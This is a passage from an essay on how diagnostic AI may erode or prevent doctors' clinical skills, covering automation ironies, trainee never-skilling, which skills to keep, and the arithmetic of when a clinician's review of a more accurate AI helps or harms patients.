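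Monitoring an automated system is no easier: experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone must then notice when an alarm fails. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whose successors would never have run a plant by hand. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because operators so rarely intervene.

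Diagnostic AI may be harder to supervise than the machines she had in mind. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that an autopilot typically disengages outside its normal range and hands control to the pilots. A program that reads X-rays may keep reading them outside its normal range, as in the earlier example of the portable machine, so the doctor gets no signal to take over.

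All of this assumes that the AI is not yet *safe when it fails*, meaning that it makes errors which a practised doctor would catch and nothing else would. It also assumes that a doctor can usefully supervise a machine that diagnoses better than she does. Bainbridge herself wrote that the human monitor of an automated plant "has been given an impossible task". If the plant installed a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree.

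A made-up example shows how serious this objection is. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses wrong, a doctor working alone gets 100 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 108 patients, and the AI will be right about 99 of them. Unless the doctor can tell which nine the AI got wrong, patients do better if she always defers, in which case her skill doesn't help them. If lack of practice raises her errors to 200, she could still in principle catch eight of the AI's ten errors instead of nine, but her false objections would double from 99 to 198.

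*Beyond Time Saved*, an article on evaluating AI documentation software, cites two findings that offer some evidence for this worry. In one study, clinicians abandoned a correct judgement in about 5% of prescribing cases after receiving wrong automated advice. In another, doctors with access to ChatGPT did no better than doctors without it, although ChatGPT alone did better than both groups.

Ahmad's argument holds up best for gross failures. A doctor can notice that the software has started drawing boxes around every fold of the bowel without being the better diagnostician. Bainbridge allows for this kind of supervision, in which the operator can't check each decision but can still judge whether the results look acceptable. It requires knowing what normal results look like, which probably takes much less skill than finding a flat 4 mm adenoma unaided. Engineers can help by following her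 advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously". If the AI were nearly perfect and broke down only in obvious ways, the argument would justify keeping some familiarity with the work, but hardly the full skill.

### Hospitals that cannot work without the tool

In their literature review *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues use the term "system embrittlement" for what can happen to health care as its staff forget how to work without AI. A brittle system works well until it suddenly breaks, so on an ordinary day the hospital may run better than it ever did. If one radiologist has lost the skill to read a scan without AI, a colleague can do it, but if all of them have lost it, nobody can.

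Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) argue in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that nearly everyone may eventually depend on the same AI system. If several programs perform the same task, every hospital has a duty to buy the best one, since an inferior program would harm its patients. The program with the most users collects the most data and so improves fastest. An incompetent doctor might harm dozens of patients, but a fault in a system used almost everywhere could affect hundreds of thousands, and deskilled doctors would be slower to notice it.

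The evidence for brittleness is thin. Natali and colleagues found 22 relevant papers and extracted 17 concerns about deskilling from them, including damage to the integrity of the whole system. But the papers are interviews, reviews, essays and opinion pieces that record what informed people fear. None measured how a hospital with deskilled clinicians copes when its AI stops working.

This argument loses its force only if the AI is nearly always available as well as nearly always right. An AI that never misread a scan could still go offline, and not every hospital has one. Robert Wachter, despite his "So what?", warned that deskilling could be dangerous during the current transition even if the tools were perfect, because a doctor used to AI may take a job somewhere that doesn't have it.

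Sparrow and Hatherley expect the practical worry to fade as AI becomes more reliable, but Bainbridge's final irony is that the longer staff go without a failure, the less prepared they will be for one. Both can be true. If the AI fails a tenth as often, and each failure harms five times as many patients because staff are out of practice, total harm falls by half. A hospital can therefore become safer overall even though its patients are in more danger whenever the AI fails.

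The hospital could also prepare for failures without preserving everyone's skill. Bainbridge advises automatically stopping processes that are easy and cheap to stop. The hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy, but a patient with a suspected stroke can't wait, so it needs either practised people or a second system for such cases. Sparrow and Hatherley warn that a second AI is expensive, mainly because the hospital has to fit each one into its records and routines, and that the money might help patients more directly if spent elsewhere. That objection also applies to money spent on keeping doctors in practice.

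### What else doctors learn by diagnosing

While diagnosing a patient, a doctor also asks him questions, examines him, hears, for example, that he has stopped taking his tablets, and explains what she thinks is wrong. If diagnosing is how she learns to do these things well, a doctor who leaves diagnosis to a machine will get worse at them too.

Monteith, Glenn and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine* (2026) that doctors often come to understand a patient over several visits, from appearance and body language as well as words. Ophthalmologists quoted by Natali and colleagues worry that trainees will diagnose from a detailed scan of the retina without thoroughly examining the patient. A program that checks the scan for diabetic damage may well be right about that damage, but it won't detect that the patient has lost weight since the spring or seems confused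 about her insulin.

In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) call the ability at stake "adaptive expertise", which means applying what one knows in unfamiliar and ambiguous situations. They predict that clinicians who learn with constant prompts will do well when the prompts fit but struggle with atypical patients. They concede in this opinion article that systematic evidence is limited.

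Medical imaging is also a precedent against this argument. Before X-rays and CT scans, doctors recognised pneumonia partly from slight changes in a patient's breathing. Dias Duran writes in *Deskilling of medical professionals* that doctors relied less on this ability once they had scans, and that patients received better care. Doctors evidently didn't stop observing their patients altogether.

Dias Duran also describes the researcher Timothy Hoff's interviews with primary care doctors who had begun to use electronic records and written guidelines. The doctors reported that they knew less, that their patients trusted them less, and that they treated people with the same chronic disease too much alike. These are the doctors' own impressions. Dias Duran attributes part of the problem to organisations that demanded complete records, which led doctors to prioritise filling them in over examining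 patients. A hospital could therefore do the same damage even with a perfect AI, and it might avoid that damage with a mediocre one by demanding less record-keeping.

#### Moral skill and care

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whose work Dias Duran draws on, extends the argument to ethics. Following Aristotle, she holds that people acquire good moral judgement by making decisions in particular situations, and lose it when they stop. She calls this loss *moral deskilling*. El Tarhouny and Farghaly fear that it would leave clinicians less able to recognise when an AI's suggestion conflicts with what a patient values. Even if an AI correctly finds a slow-growing prostate cancer in an 84-year-old man, whether to treat it depends on how he weighs a slightly longer life against incontinence.

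This argument doesn't depend on how often the AI errs, so it would hold even if the AI were nearly perfect. But it assumes that doctors develop the judgement by diagnosing, which is doubtful. The doctor who advises the man of 84 usually relies on a pathologist, who may never have met him, to read his biopsy. Doctors could presumably get better at such conversations by having more of them. The link between diagnosing and judgement is more plausible in psychiatry or general practice, where doctors also use the conversation to reach the diagnosis. Dias Duran acknowledges that the evidence on moral deskilling is ambiguous.

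*From data to meaning*, an article on judgement in nursing, makes a stronger claim. It cites the case of Lois Forer, an American judge who resigned when sentencing guidelines left her too little room to deliberate. The article argues that a person who no longer judges loses something as a moral agent, even if such rules are accurate on average. Sparrow and Hatherley similarly distinguish practical worries about deskilling from the view that exercising some skills is valuable in itself. They argue that someone who let an AI decide what to want from life would be no better off for it, however good its decisions.

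That seems right about a person's own life, but doctors make diagnoses for other people. A patient could reasonably object to a less accurate diagnosis whose main advantage is preserving her doctor's wisdom. Sparrow and Hatherley would probably agree with her, since they also hold that doctors must defer to machines wherever this improves outcomes.

Their argument about care is more modest. Medicine is a caring profession, and machines can't care, so each task a machine takes over may leave the doctor with fewer chances to show concern. Patients who think their doctor is merely repeating a computer's advice may also be less inclined to follow it. Sparrow and Hatherley acknowledge that patients might sensibly choose an impersonal machine that cures them over warm care with an uncertain outcome. But they doubt that patients will often face so stark a choice, because medicine that includes care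 probably works better.

Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that AI will give doctors more time for caring, because hospitals can count patients more easily than kindness and will be tempted to use the time to treat more patients. This is a good objection to the way hospitals are run, but reading scans by hand to stay in practice doesn't give a doctor more time to sit with her patients either.

They also worry that a powerful tool for deciding how to treat people will crowd out discussion of what the treatment is for. In 2019 they expected machines to be unable to reason about such questions for the foreseeable future. Chatbots now discuss them at length, so that prediction has not held up well. Their other claim is that moral advice deserves to be taken seriously only from someone who can stand behind it, and more capable machines don't refute that. This claim supports keeping a doctor in the conversation,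 whether or not she could have made the diagnosis.

### When the diseases themselves change

A doctor's expertise can also fail even if she has forgotten nothing. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, argues that this is happening in precision medicine, in which doctors choose treatments according to molecular and statistical differences between patients. Doctors learn to diagnose by learning categories, such as "breast cancer" or "remission", and in time these shape what they notice. Precision medicine keeps changing the categories. It splits breast cancer into subtypes with different outlooks and treatments. It also groups patients who used to be in different categories, so a drug may target a mutation whichever organ the tumour grew in.

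His clearest example is *minimal residual disease*. After treatment for a blood cancer, a patient may be in remission by every conventional criterion while a very sensitive test still detects traces of the cancer. A doctor who learned to tell remission from relapse then has to decide what to do about a state that is neither. AI makes this harder when it sorts patients into groups with different expected outcomes without explaining why the outcomes differ.

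This isn't deskilling in the usual sense, because the doctor hasn't lost anything through lack of practice. Germenis keeps the word because a skill that used to be sufficient no longer is. He points out that the two problems call for different tests. One can detect ordinary deskilling by checking whether a doctor can still do the task without the AI. Detecting the kind Germenis describes would mean asking the doctor to explain why patients who used to share a diagnosis now belong in different groups.

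The argument applies even if the AI is right. A better AI might make the problem worse by producing more useful groups that nobody has learned to think about. But the argument only partly supports preserving diagnostic skill. Germenis believes the old skills remain necessary, though practising the old diagnoses wouldn't supply what is missing. He recommends teaching doctors to use disease categories competently while remembering that people drew them up for particular purposes and may redraw them. He acknowledges that medicine has always revised its categories, but claims that the revisions now come repeatedly and affect treatment directly. He offers this claim as a way to notice a problem that researchers have yet to measure.

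### A loss that is hard to notice and hard to undo

A surgeon who stops operating for five years knows that she is out of practice, but a radiologist who reads scans with AI has no such warning, because she reads as many as ever and her results are good. Macnamara and colleagues argue that experts in her position may not realise that their skill is fading, because they still do the work but no longer exercise part of the skill. The better the AI, the harder the decline is to notice. Ahmad called this "the quiet erosion of fundamental skills" in an editorial quoted by Healthcare in Europe.

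Pilots provide some evidence about which skills fade first. Macnamara and colleagues describe a study of pilots who trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers flying highly automated aircraft. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. They did much worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next, and at recognising and handling instrument failures. Diagnosis is mostly this sort of mental work, so diagnostic skill may fade faster than skill at handling an endoscope.

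Natali and colleagues report that the psychologist Gary Klein fears a "second singularity", a point at which people have delegated so much to intelligent systems that they irreversibly lose their know-how. This seems too pessimistic about individual doctors, since the Norwegian endoscopists described earlier did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. But a whole profession can lose a skill entirely once no one remembers how to perform the task, as Sparrow and Hatherley note. Textbooks wouldn't be enough to bring it back if Bainbridge is right that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback.

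Losing diagnostic skill would be hard to reverse, which matters because nobody knows how good the AI will turn out to be. If hospitals maintain the skill and the AI proves excellent, they will have wasted some money on training and can stop. If they let the skill go and the AI falls short, or a later version is worse, they may need years to rebuild the skill, with few people left to teach it or to judge the next system. The argument would fail if everyone could be sure that the AI would stay nearly perfect in nearly all circumstances, and Macnamara and colleagues accept that maintaining the skill might then be unnecessary. They doubt that medicine will get there, because new viruses and unusual injuries keep producing cases unlike anything in the training data.

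The best reply is that hospitals can detect deskilling and later doctors could relearn lost skills. A doctor may not notice her own decline, but her hospital can by comparing her results without AI over time, as the Polish researchers did. Hospitals also store millions of images, many with a biopsy result attached, so a later generation could practise on them and check its answers even if its teachers had retired. That would be slow and expensive, and it would work far better for learning to spot polyps than for learning to question a frightened patient.

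The irreversibility of skill loss also doesn't establish which skills are worth paying to keep. One could have made the same argument for listening to a patient's breathing to detect pneumonia, but few people would now pay every doctor to maintain that skill.

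## Keeping some skills and letting others go

Even people who welcome the loss of some old skills rarely want doctors to stop noticing that a patient is getting worse. The most common view in Aquino and colleagues' interviews was this middle position, that some skills should be kept and others let go. Anyone applying it needs a rule for deciding which skills to keep. They also need to specify whose skills they mean, because a 55-year-old specialist and a 22-year-old student could lose different things.

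### Three groups of skills

In *Neverskilling*, an essay about trainees who have never worked without AI, Samir Grover sorts clinical skills by how safely doctors can hand them over. He says some can be handed over completely, such as working out complex doses for treatments like chemotherapy. Doctors used to do this by hand with printed charts called nomograms, but electronic prescribing systems do it now. Grover thinks few educators would insist on the charts, provided the systems are robust, audited and backed by safety checks.

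The example suits him because the calculation has one right answer. Many chemotherapy doses depend on the patient's body surface area in square metres, which a common formula estimates as

√(height in cm × weight in kg / 3600)

A patient who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg has a surface area of 1.82 square metres, so she needs 136 mg of a drug dosed at 75 mg per square metre. She gains nothing from her oncologist being able to calculate this on paper. But if someone enters her weight in pounds, as 154, the software will apply the same formula and give a dose of 202 mg. Unless the software compares the new weight with the last one, a person has to notice that the dose is too high, so that skill isn't yet safe to give up.

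Grover thinks doctors can only partly hand over polyp detection to AI. If AI consistently finds more adenomas, he would rely on it in routine screening. He would still have doctors keep a minimum level of skill in unaided detection and systematic inspection, for days when the AI is unavailable and for patients unlike those in its training data.

Grover admits that it is hard to define the skills that doctors can't easily hand over. His examples include clinical reasoning, spotting early signs of deterioration, knowing when to call for help, and explaining uncertainty to a patient. An AI from 2024 already matched well-trained physicians at clinical reasoning in the Harvard-led comparison described earlier, so the case for keeping that skill can't be that machines are bad at it. Grover's reason is that a clinician needs her own understanding of an illness to recognise when a suggestion doesn't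 fit the patient. A skill may therefore be worth keeping even where the AI is better on average, but only if doctors who have it catch the AI's errors.

Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol take a similar view in a 2025 *Lancet* article. According to the extract in Pakenham-Walsh's *The Lancet* (2025), they ask how clinicians can preserve "core clinical skills", which implies that other skills are not core. They think the result depends on how people design AI, fit it into clinical work and train around it. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* places clinical tasks along a line from human-centred practice to full automation. This is probably more accurate than sorting them into three groups, but harder to turn into a curriculum.

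### Measuring what the doctor adds

Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford programme for evaluating medical AI, proposes using measurements to decide which skills doctors should keep. Awesome Capital's *AI Eroding Cognitive Skills in Doctors* (2025), a repost of a Medscape article, describes his proposal. Researchers would list the ways doctors use AI and, for each task, compare the AI's performance alone with its performance alongside a doctor. Educators could then decide where doctors should focus their limited attention and which skills they must keep teaching and testing.

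Suppose an AI reads 90 of 100 wrist X-rays correctly alone, and 96 when a radiologist works with it. Suppose also that the same AI measures lung nodules correctly 98 times in 100 alone, and 97 times after the radiologist adjusts its measurements. On these figures, she should keep up her skill at reading wrist X-rays but can stop measuring nodules.

Real tasks differ in this way too. In a randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who had help from a language model diagnosed more accurately than students alone or the model alone. But in one of the studies mentioned in the previous section, ChatGPT alone did better than the doctors who had access to it.

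However, this method can undervalue a skill that has already faded. The radiologist raised the score from 90 to 96 with a skill she had built up by reading wrists. If her hospital lets that skill fade and repeats the comparison five years later, she and the AI may score 90 together, and she will appear to add nothing. The hospital would then drop the skill because of a result its own neglect had caused. To avoid this, researchers have to test doctors who still practise the skill. They also have to allow for poor software, since Goh himself thinks much depends on how and when a program alerts the doctor.

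His Stanford colleague Nigam Shah wants AI to take over drudgery first, as blood analysers did, and to leave the difficult cases until later. He wonders why anyone would start with diagnosis and treatment planning, "for which we spend 10 years training the physician".

### Why trainees are a different case

Many people accept that specialists will lose a skill but object when students never acquire it. Robert Wachter, who was content to forget how to read a map, says in AAMC's *Artificial intelligence in medical education* that the right decision about AI for a practising doctor may be the wrong one for a trainee. He would let students skip the Krebs cycle (the reactions by which cells release energy) and the mechanisms of ten seizure drugs. But he wants them to know to ask a breathless patient about swollen legs. He also wants them to write their own notes and list the possible diagnoses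 themselves before software does either for them.

One intensive-care case shows how much an expert can contribute when using AI. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, a physician in Boston, described it in WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025). A test on his patient, who was on a ventilator, indicated streptococcal pneumonia, and the team wanted to switch to an antibiotic aimed at that bacterium. Abdulnour remembered that the patient had also tested positive a few months earlier, and wondered whether the test was picking up the old infection. He asked OpenEvidence, which answered that this was possible and gave sources. He read the whole answer, checked the references and kept the patient on broad-spectrum antibiotics. The patient recovered enough to come off the ventilator, and later tests supported the decision.

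Abdulnour had to think of the question before the AI could give a good answer. A trainee who saw nothing odd in the positive test would have had no reason to ask it. Rachael Bedard describes the same difference between experienced doctors and trainees in *AI made me a better doctor. It's made medicine students worse*. She is confident that she has mastered what doctors do and uses AI to keep up with the facts, but she worries about her students and residents.

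Abdulnour and two colleagues reviewed the problem in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2025. Their review, which Medical Brief summarises, draws on more than 70 publications and treats never-skilling as a separate hazard from deskilling. They advise teachers to admit that they are still learning to use AI, and to work through the uncertainty with their trainees.

Ke, Jin, Ong and colleagues developed the argument further in a 2026 article in Nature Medicine. In *Never-Skilling*, Matt Bell explains their idea of "false proficiency", which is competence that lasts only as long as the AI is there. He imagines a student who presents a case impressively but stalls when her supervisor asks her to put the laptop aside and reason aloud. She isn't lazy and the AI was right, but she hadn't done the reasoning herself, and her supervisor would not have found out without asking.

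Like Margondai and colleagues, Ke and colleagues doubt that earlier tools are a reassuring precedent, because a language model can go from the patient's history to a treatment plan by itself. They add that doctors tended to become over-reliant on scans after they had learned the basics, while students now encounter AI before they have done so.

Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, argued in the Guardian in 2026 that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may recover the ability, but one who never learned may never gain it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*专家警示医学生过度依赖AI*, 2026). Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses, miss some, feel embarrassed and remember the ones they had missed. Now they can ask the AI tool OpenEvidence for a nearly complete list.

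The list of possible diagnoses matters because common complaints have many causes. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) cites an American study of about 42.6 million emergency visits for chest pain. Only 5.1% were due to acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, and more than half had causes outside the heart. A trainee who always starts from the AI's list never practises making her own.

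Learning theory supports this worry less neatly than its proponents suggest. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, names several theories that Ke and colleagues rely on, including the expertise-reversal effect. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, guidance helps a learner who has no mental model of a problem but may get in her way once she has one. By itself, this would be a reason to give AI to beginners and take it away from experts. Ke and colleagues can avoid that conclusion because they distinguish software that delivers answers from software that asks questions and makes the learner reason. A finished diagnosis gives beginners little of the guidance they need in how to reach one.

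### What studies of trainees have found

The few studies of medical trainees don't show that AI stops them from acquiring skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists, some trained with AI detection and some without. They concluded that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' future colonoscopies. Six doctors are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if AI caused never-skilling. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors whom Pedersen and colleagues followed also performed no worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced.

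Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, mentions a study in which radiology residents' error rates fell after they examined X-rays with AI. Laurah Turner, who leads AI education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told her that nobody has done the matched comparisons that could reconcile such findings with the Polish result. The dental evidence is weaker. Quinn cites a systematic review of AI that helps students find tooth decay on X-rays. The review found some improvement in detection but little sign that the learning lasted.

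Two studies of medical students' reasoning seem to conflict at first. In *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) followed 372 students through a year of supervised hospital work. Those who took more part in AI-assisted diagnosis later reported better critical thinking. In a randomised trial, Teng and colleagues gave 25 multiple-choice cases to 111 students who had not yet begun clinical work. Correct explanations from a language model didn't improve their scores, and plausible but wrong explanations lowered them.

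*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) suggests that supervision and active engagement may explain the difference. That is possible, but neither study measures what a trainee can do alone after years with AI. Yang and colleagues relied on students' ratings of themselves, and a student with false proficiency would presumably rate herself highly. Teng and colleagues tested students while they were reading the explanations, so the trial shows that an AI can mislead beginners while they are using it, but not whether they learn its mistakes.

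The clearest evidence of harm comes from outside medicine. Bell cites an experiment in school mathematics in which pupils with an unrestricted AI tutor scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it, and the pupils who were already struggling lost most. Medical students are older and more highly selected, and they will face patients as well as exams, so the result may not carry over. Gustavo Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls never-skilling "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon", and Bell reports that Ke and colleagues say the same. The case for treating trainees more cautiously therefore rests mainly on how hard a mistake would be to correct, and only slightly on evidence of harm.

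### A trainee who never turns the AI off

Grover considers a trainee who does nearly all her early colonoscopies with AI detection on. Her patients probably benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a randomised trial in which the adenoma detection rate was 13 percentage points higher for trainees with AI than for those without it, a relative increase of 41%. This implies rates of about 45% with AI and 32% without. Among beginners the relative increase was 58%.

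An endoscopist can hand some parts of a colonoscopy over to software completely. It can time how long she takes to withdraw the colonoscope, score how clean the bowel is and check that she has examined all of it. Never learning to time herself would do little harm, as long as someone audits the software.

Finding polyps is more complicated because it involves both watching the screen and steering the camera, and the AI takes over only the watching. Grover expects the trainee to develop less of a search pattern of her own and to rely on the software's cues to judge whether she has looked carefully enough. This could be a serious weakness even with an excellent AI, because the software can't mark a polyp hidden behind a fold until she steers the camera to look there. Grover would have her do some sessions with the AI off, and a later section examines the disadvantage to the patients in those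 sessions. Her supervisors would discuss her technique after each session, and would check that she inspects the bowel adequately in a few unaided colonoscopies before letting her work alone.

The skills she can't easily hand over are less at risk than one might expect. If the AI draws a box around a bubble, she has to recognise that it's a bubble. If the sedated patient's oxygen level falls, she has to stop and deal with it. She can learn both while the AI is on, and the false boxes may give her useful practice. For this trainee, the AI mainly threatens the skill in the middle of Grover's scheme.

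### Can judgement be learned without the skill beneath it?

The example works partly because a colonoscopy divides into fairly distinct tasks, and critics doubt that diagnosis as a whole can be divided this way. If doctors learn to judge a diagnosis only by making many diagnoses themselves, Grover's plan to hand the routine work to AI and leave the judgement to doctors will fail.

*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a small study in dermatology, lends some support to the idea that doctors need the same knowledge to judge how likely they are to be right as they need to make the diagnosis. Oakley (2026), in *Never-Skilling*, describes how people might acquire that knowledge. A learner makes her own prediction, finds out that it was wrong and adjusts her mental model. She can later use the models she has built this way to judge whether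 an AI is right. A student who only reads the AI's answer makes no prediction, so she never finds an error that would lead her to adjust her model.

Medicine already separates judging a result from the skill of producing it. Doctors interpret blood counts although they no longer count cells, and surgeons act on biopsy reports that they couldn't have written. These examples show that not every doctor needs every skill. But in both cases a technologist or pathologist still has the skill, and the doctor can call them, so the examples don't show that a profession can judge results when none of its members could have produced them.

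A better reply is that a doctor may need to learn a skill without having to keep it. Ke and colleagues propose three phases of training based on this principle. Students first learn to reason without AI, then practise catching errors that their teachers have planted in its output, and only then work with it under supervision. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly suggests restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. This principle would explain why the same person can be relaxed about experts losing a skill but strict about students learning it. But nobody knows how much unaided work trainees need, or whether a doctor's judgement fades along with the skill that produced it.

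Others would teach judgement with AI from the start. Turner's college uses AI exercises from the first year, and she reports signs of improvement when the software requires effort from the student. Wachter wants tools that make trainees commit to an answer before the AI comments on it. This delay may reduce accuracy only slightly. Life.hu's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026) describes an American trial with 70 doctors, who averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave a second opinion, and 75% with conventional resources. These doctors had already learned to diagnose, so the trial can't show that students would learn by the same method.

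The objection is therefore strong for clinical reasoning and weak for dose calculations, with polyp detection somewhere in between. Dividing clinicians into experts and trainees is also too simple. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced clinician may know very little about a particular presentation. A cardiologist with twenty years' experience who lets the AI diagnose her first case of a rare heart disease is in much the same position as the student.

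### Who sorts the skills, and how often

At present, many skills are kept or lost without anyone deciding which should be. Bell notes that when a hospital buys an AI tool for its wards, it also determines what the students on those wards will practise. The managers who buy the tool may never think about students. He adds that the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of decision-support software doesn't address its use in education.

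Grover wants training programmes and regulators to discuss openly what they expect of future clinicians. ICT&health's *Experts warn* reports a similar call for regulators, professional associations and accreditation bodies to issue guidance and update it regularly. Specialist societies seem well placed to do this for their own procedures, and Pedersen and colleagues note that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI. But a society of endoscopists has an interest in the value of endoscopists' skills, and a hospital has an interest in cheaper work, so it would help if both had to support their arguments with comparisons like Goh's.

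Any decision about which skills to keep will go out of date. Wachter says that students need to remain expert in diagnosis "at least for now", and that nobody knows what a physician's life will be like in 30 years. A medical education takes about a decade, while developers release new models every few months. If educators let a skill go each time an AI passes a test, students in successive years will learn different things, and eventually few protected skills may remain.

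People who favour keeping only some skills can answer that hospitals and medical schools need different timetables. A hospital can change how its specialists use a tool within weeks, and change back if the results are bad. A medical school can't easily give a graduate the practice she missed, so it should wait to drop a skill until the AI alone has done as well as the AI and a practised doctor together, over several versions of the software and in hospitals like those where its graduates will work.

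## Whether a clinician can correct a more accurate AI

As an AI becomes more accurate, the doctor who reviews its diagnoses has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that she could wrongly change. One can therefore calculate how good a reviewer she must be to improve on an AI that diagnoses better than she does, and what changes if she loses skill.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The doctor corrects a share *d* of its wrong answers and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right ones. After her review, the remaining errors are the ones she failed to correct and the ones she introduced, so the final error rate is

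*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without her it would be *e*. Her review helps only if the errors she removes, *ed*, outnumber the errors she adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives the condition

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. An AI that errs in 10% of cases is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so the doctor must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, she must be more than 49 times as likely.

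Suppose a skilled doctor corrects half of the AI's errors and overrides 3% of its right answers. If the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 patients, she corrects 50 and adds 27, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.7%. If her hospital then buys an AI that makes only 20 errors, she corrects 10 and adds 29, so the error rate rises from 2% to about 3.9%. She is no worse at her job than before, but patients would now do better if she left the AI's answers alone. A reviewer raises the error rate whenever the AI's own error rate is below *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *d* is the share of the AI's errors the reviewer corrects and *f* is the share of its right answers the reviewer overrides. For this doctor, the threshold is 5.7%.

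*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves an equivalent result for yes-or-no diagnoses. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, and she keeps every diagnosis they agree on, the two together are more accurate than either alone if and only if her overrides are right more often than wrong. A hospital could check this by following up only the cases in which its doctors overrode the AI.

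To meet the condition, the doctor needs to recognise the cases in which she is more likely to be right than the AI, rather than just override less often, which would also let more of the AI's errors through. Campagner and colleagues call this ability metacognitive sensitivity. It is easiest to exercise when she knows something the AI doesn't. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula may predict quite well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has a broken leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, a radiologist who has heard that a patient had part of a lung removed can correct an AI that reports the lung as collapsed, and doing so takes little of the skill she may have lost.

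### When the reviewer loses skill

Suppose the doctor loses skill and becomes more deferential. She now corrects only 20% of the AI's errors, but she also overrides only 1% of its right answers.

| | AI errs in 10% of cases | AI errs in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10% | 2% |
| AI reviewed by the skilled doctor | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| AI reviewed by the deskilled doctor | 8.9% | 2.6% |

In the first column, losing the skill means 12 fewer correct diagnoses in every 1,000, which is an argument for keeping it. But the skilled doctor does more harm than the deskilled one in the second column because she interferes more, and that is an argument for accepting the loss. The two doctors do equally well when the AI errs in 6.25% of cases.

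Doctors express both worries. Kolata (2026), in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, reports that Jonathan Chen, an internist at Stanford, and many of his colleagues are asking when to "just get out of the way and let a computer take over". Jeffrey Linder, an internist at Northwestern, dreads "a stupid A.I.-dependent doctor" who stops thinking. On these figures, a skilled doctor should get out of the way when the AI's error rate falls below 5.7%, and Linder's fear is justified when it is above 6.25%, because the skilled doctor is then a better reviewer than the deskilled one.

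The second column supports deskilling less than it seems to. Its best result comes from having no reviewer, so it is mainly evidence against case-level oversight, in which a clinician reviews every diagnosis. The column's figures also depend on the assumption that a doctor who loses skill becomes more deferential. If she keeps an expert's confidence and still overrides 3% of the AI's right answers while correcting only 20% of its errors, the final error rate is 10.7% with the weaker AI and 4.5% with the better one. Deskilling then harms patients with either AI. A doctor could realistically stay that confident if Macnamara and colleagues are right that experts may not notice their skill fading.

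The formula also ignores the doctor's time. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) applies a fixed penalty for every chest X-ray on which its model consults a radiologist. Consulting her is then worthwhile only if she corrects enough more errors than she introduces to offset the penalty.

### Errors of unequal weight

An average error rate counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary repeat scan as one error each. With the better AI, the skilled doctor corrects 10 errors per 1,000 patients and adds 29. Her review is well worth having if the 10 are missed cancers and the 29 are harmless repeat scans, but it does even more harm than the average error rate indicates if she corrects false alarms and dismisses real cancers.

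To allow for this, suppose the errors she corrects are *k* times as harmful as the errors she adds. With the better AI, the skilled doctor's review does more good than harm once *k* exceeds about 2.9. Above about 3.3, her review is also better than it would be if she were deskilled. Threefold differences in harm are not unusual in medicine, so even an AI error rate as low as 2% doesn't by itself make the skill useless. But this argument holds only if the doctor mostly corrects serious errors, and an average error rate doesn't measure that.

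*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, on cases the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time by themselves and 53% of the time with the AI's advice. When the AI withheld its doubtful answers, their accuracy recovered to 62%, but they also missed more disease than before. Whether patients benefited depends on how serious the disease was.

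### How doctors and AI have done together

The older experiments mostly used weak AI, but they are still the broadest evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, only some of which involved doctors. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

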